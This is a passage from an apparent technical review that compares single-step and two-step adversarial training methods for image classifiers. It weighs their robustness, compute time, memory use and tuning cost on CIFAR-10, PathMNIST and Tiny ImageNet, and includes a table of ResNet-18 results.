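The single-step methods in the benchmark all used weight averaging and label smoothing, but nobody tested PGD-2 with the same additions. In setup A, PGD-2 also used short steps, which together could reach only one perturbation radius. Judging by the benchmark's timings, two-step training there would take between about 2,460 and 2,850 seconds, depending on how many steps the PGD baseline used, compared with 2,605 seconds for LIET. Since the two would take roughly the same time, adding PGD-2 to the benchmark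 would answer much of the question of which keeps more robustness for the same compute.

Some papers on single-step methods run PGD-2 as a reference point rather than as a competing method. *SORA* treats PGD-2 and PGD-10 as upper bounds, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* calls both a reference for ideal performance. This is strange because PGD-2 takes only one more pass than FGSM. If PGD-2 is more robust than the proposed method, a practitioner may well prefer to run the extra pass.

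Most of the good single-step results are for a radius of 8/255. At 16/255, random-start FGSM collapses, and even the stable methods lose a good deal of clean or robust accuracy. The full attack also needs more compute at larger radii. *Time-Efficient Evaluation* uses PGD-20 instead of PGD-10 as its multi-step reference at 32/255. By pass count, one step then takes 10% of the reference's compute instead of 18%, and two steps take 14% instead of 27%. The second step therefore adds less compute, relative to the full attack, at the radii where a single step is most likely to fail. AutoAttack results for two and three well-sized steps at these radii are missing.

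**Stability across seeds.** LIET's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.15 points over three seeds, the same as averaged PGD, compared with 5.33 points for random-start FGSM. ELLE, a single-step method that penalises curvature, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which would be consistent with two networks near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-10, which was used to select checkpoints, ELLE averaged 50.74% and varied by only 3.46 points, so those results would not have revealed the failure.

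An unstable method can still be worth using if failures are easy to detect. If a third of runs failed, getting one good network would take 1.5 runs on average. For ELLE, that would be about 4,400 seconds, well below the 7,027 seconds for averaged PGD. But three seeds give only a rough failure rate, and detecting failures would require testing each network with more than PGD-10.

The time per run excludes the runs used to tune the settings. Four runs of N-FGSM or three of LIET take longer than one run of averaged PGD on CIFAR-10. Tuning may need to be repeated on a new dataset, where single-step methods have looked weakest. In the SORA experiments on PathMNIST, the set of tissue images, AAER, another single-step method, did as badly as N-FGSM, with 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. The SORA researchers searched for better settings for several rival methods. For some they found none that worked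 well on PathMNIST, and for others the settings that did work lowered performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

SORA is meant to avoid this tuning by using one fixed set of values, but those values also came from a search. The search covered 27 combinations on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44.87% and 49.59%. On PathMNIST, it ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%, and raising one setting from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered the chosen combination from 45.56% to the bottom of that range. PGD-2, which beat SORA on this dataset under AutoAttack, requires choosing only a step size and a starting point. Multi-step training also needs tuning, as the results with short steps show, but it usually fails less suddenly.

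PGD runs its steps one after another and can reuse the same memory for each, so adding a second step takes almost no extra memory. Some single-step methods, however, store information about every training image. On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PGI used 18.57 GB and FGSM-MEP-CS, another method that reuses past attacks, used 21.21 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for averaged PGD. N-FGSM and LIET, which avoid this storage, used 4.56 and 4.61 GB. Storing one perturbation for each of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images takes about 4.9 GB at four bytes per colour value. For the 1.28 million training images of full ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, it would take about 770 GB. Some of this could be kept in system memory, which would require more data transfer, or stored in a less precise format.

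For CIFAR-sized images at 8/255, a good single-step method is a reasonable first choice, and PGD-2 is justified only if it outperforms that method. On an unfamiliar dataset or at a larger radius, the second step looks like a worthwhile precaution for little extra compute. This judgement is based more on risk than on average accuracy, because there are so few direct comparisons.

### Spending the saved passes

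A shorter attack frees compute, most obviously for more epochs or a larger network. The runs by Jia and colleagues show that the extra epochs may help very little. The comparisons below use the best checkpoint of each run, with PGD-10 on the long schedule as the baseline.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Minutes | AutoAttack (%) | Retained | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, long schedule | 265 | 48.68 | 100% | 100% |
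| PGD-10, short schedule | 71 | 46.83 | 96% | 27% |
| PGD-2, long schedule | 77 | 44.47 | 91% | 29% |
| FGSM with learned start, long schedule | 83 | 48.50 | 99.6% | 31% |
| FGSM with learned start, short schedule | 23 | 46.21 | 95% | 9% |
| FGSM with random start, short schedule | 15 | 42.92 | 88% | 6% |

Shortening the schedule lost less robustness than cutting the attack to two steps. Random-start FGSM did better on the short schedule than on the long one, where its best checkpoint reached only 37.07%, because more epochs gave it more opportunities to collapse. Addepalli and colleagues also gained little from doubling the length of two-step training. Anyone who saves passes by using a weak attack should therefore be cautious about using them for more epochs of the same attack. Training on more varied versions of each image, as in DAJAT, was a better use of the time.

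A larger network helps more, but its longer training time quickly uses up the savings. Jia and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 with PGD-10 in 1,914 minutes, 7.2 times as long as ResNet-18. Training the larger network in ResNet-18's 265 minutes on the same schedule would allow only about 1.5 passes per visit, fewer than even FGSM needs. FGSM with a random start took 348 minutes on the larger network and reached 36.40% under AutoAttack, far below the 48.68% that ResNet-18 reached with PGD-10.

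With the learned start, the larger network took 533 minutes to train and reached 51.17% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.40% on clean images. Those accuracies are 2.5 and 4.1 points higher than the small network's with PGD-10, which took half as long to train. Training the small network by the same method as the larger one took less than a sixth of the time and gave 2.7 points less accuracy under AutoAttack.

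If a short schedule cut training time on WideResNet-34-10 by the same proportion as on ResNet-18, two-step training on the larger network would take about 140 minutes, roughly half as long as PGD-10 training on ResNet-18 with the long schedule. Robustness might still suffer. Two-step training at a fixed radius lost robustness late in training on WideResNet-34-10. ACAT prevented this over 110 epochs by raising the radius during training, but a short schedule would have to raise it about four times as fast.
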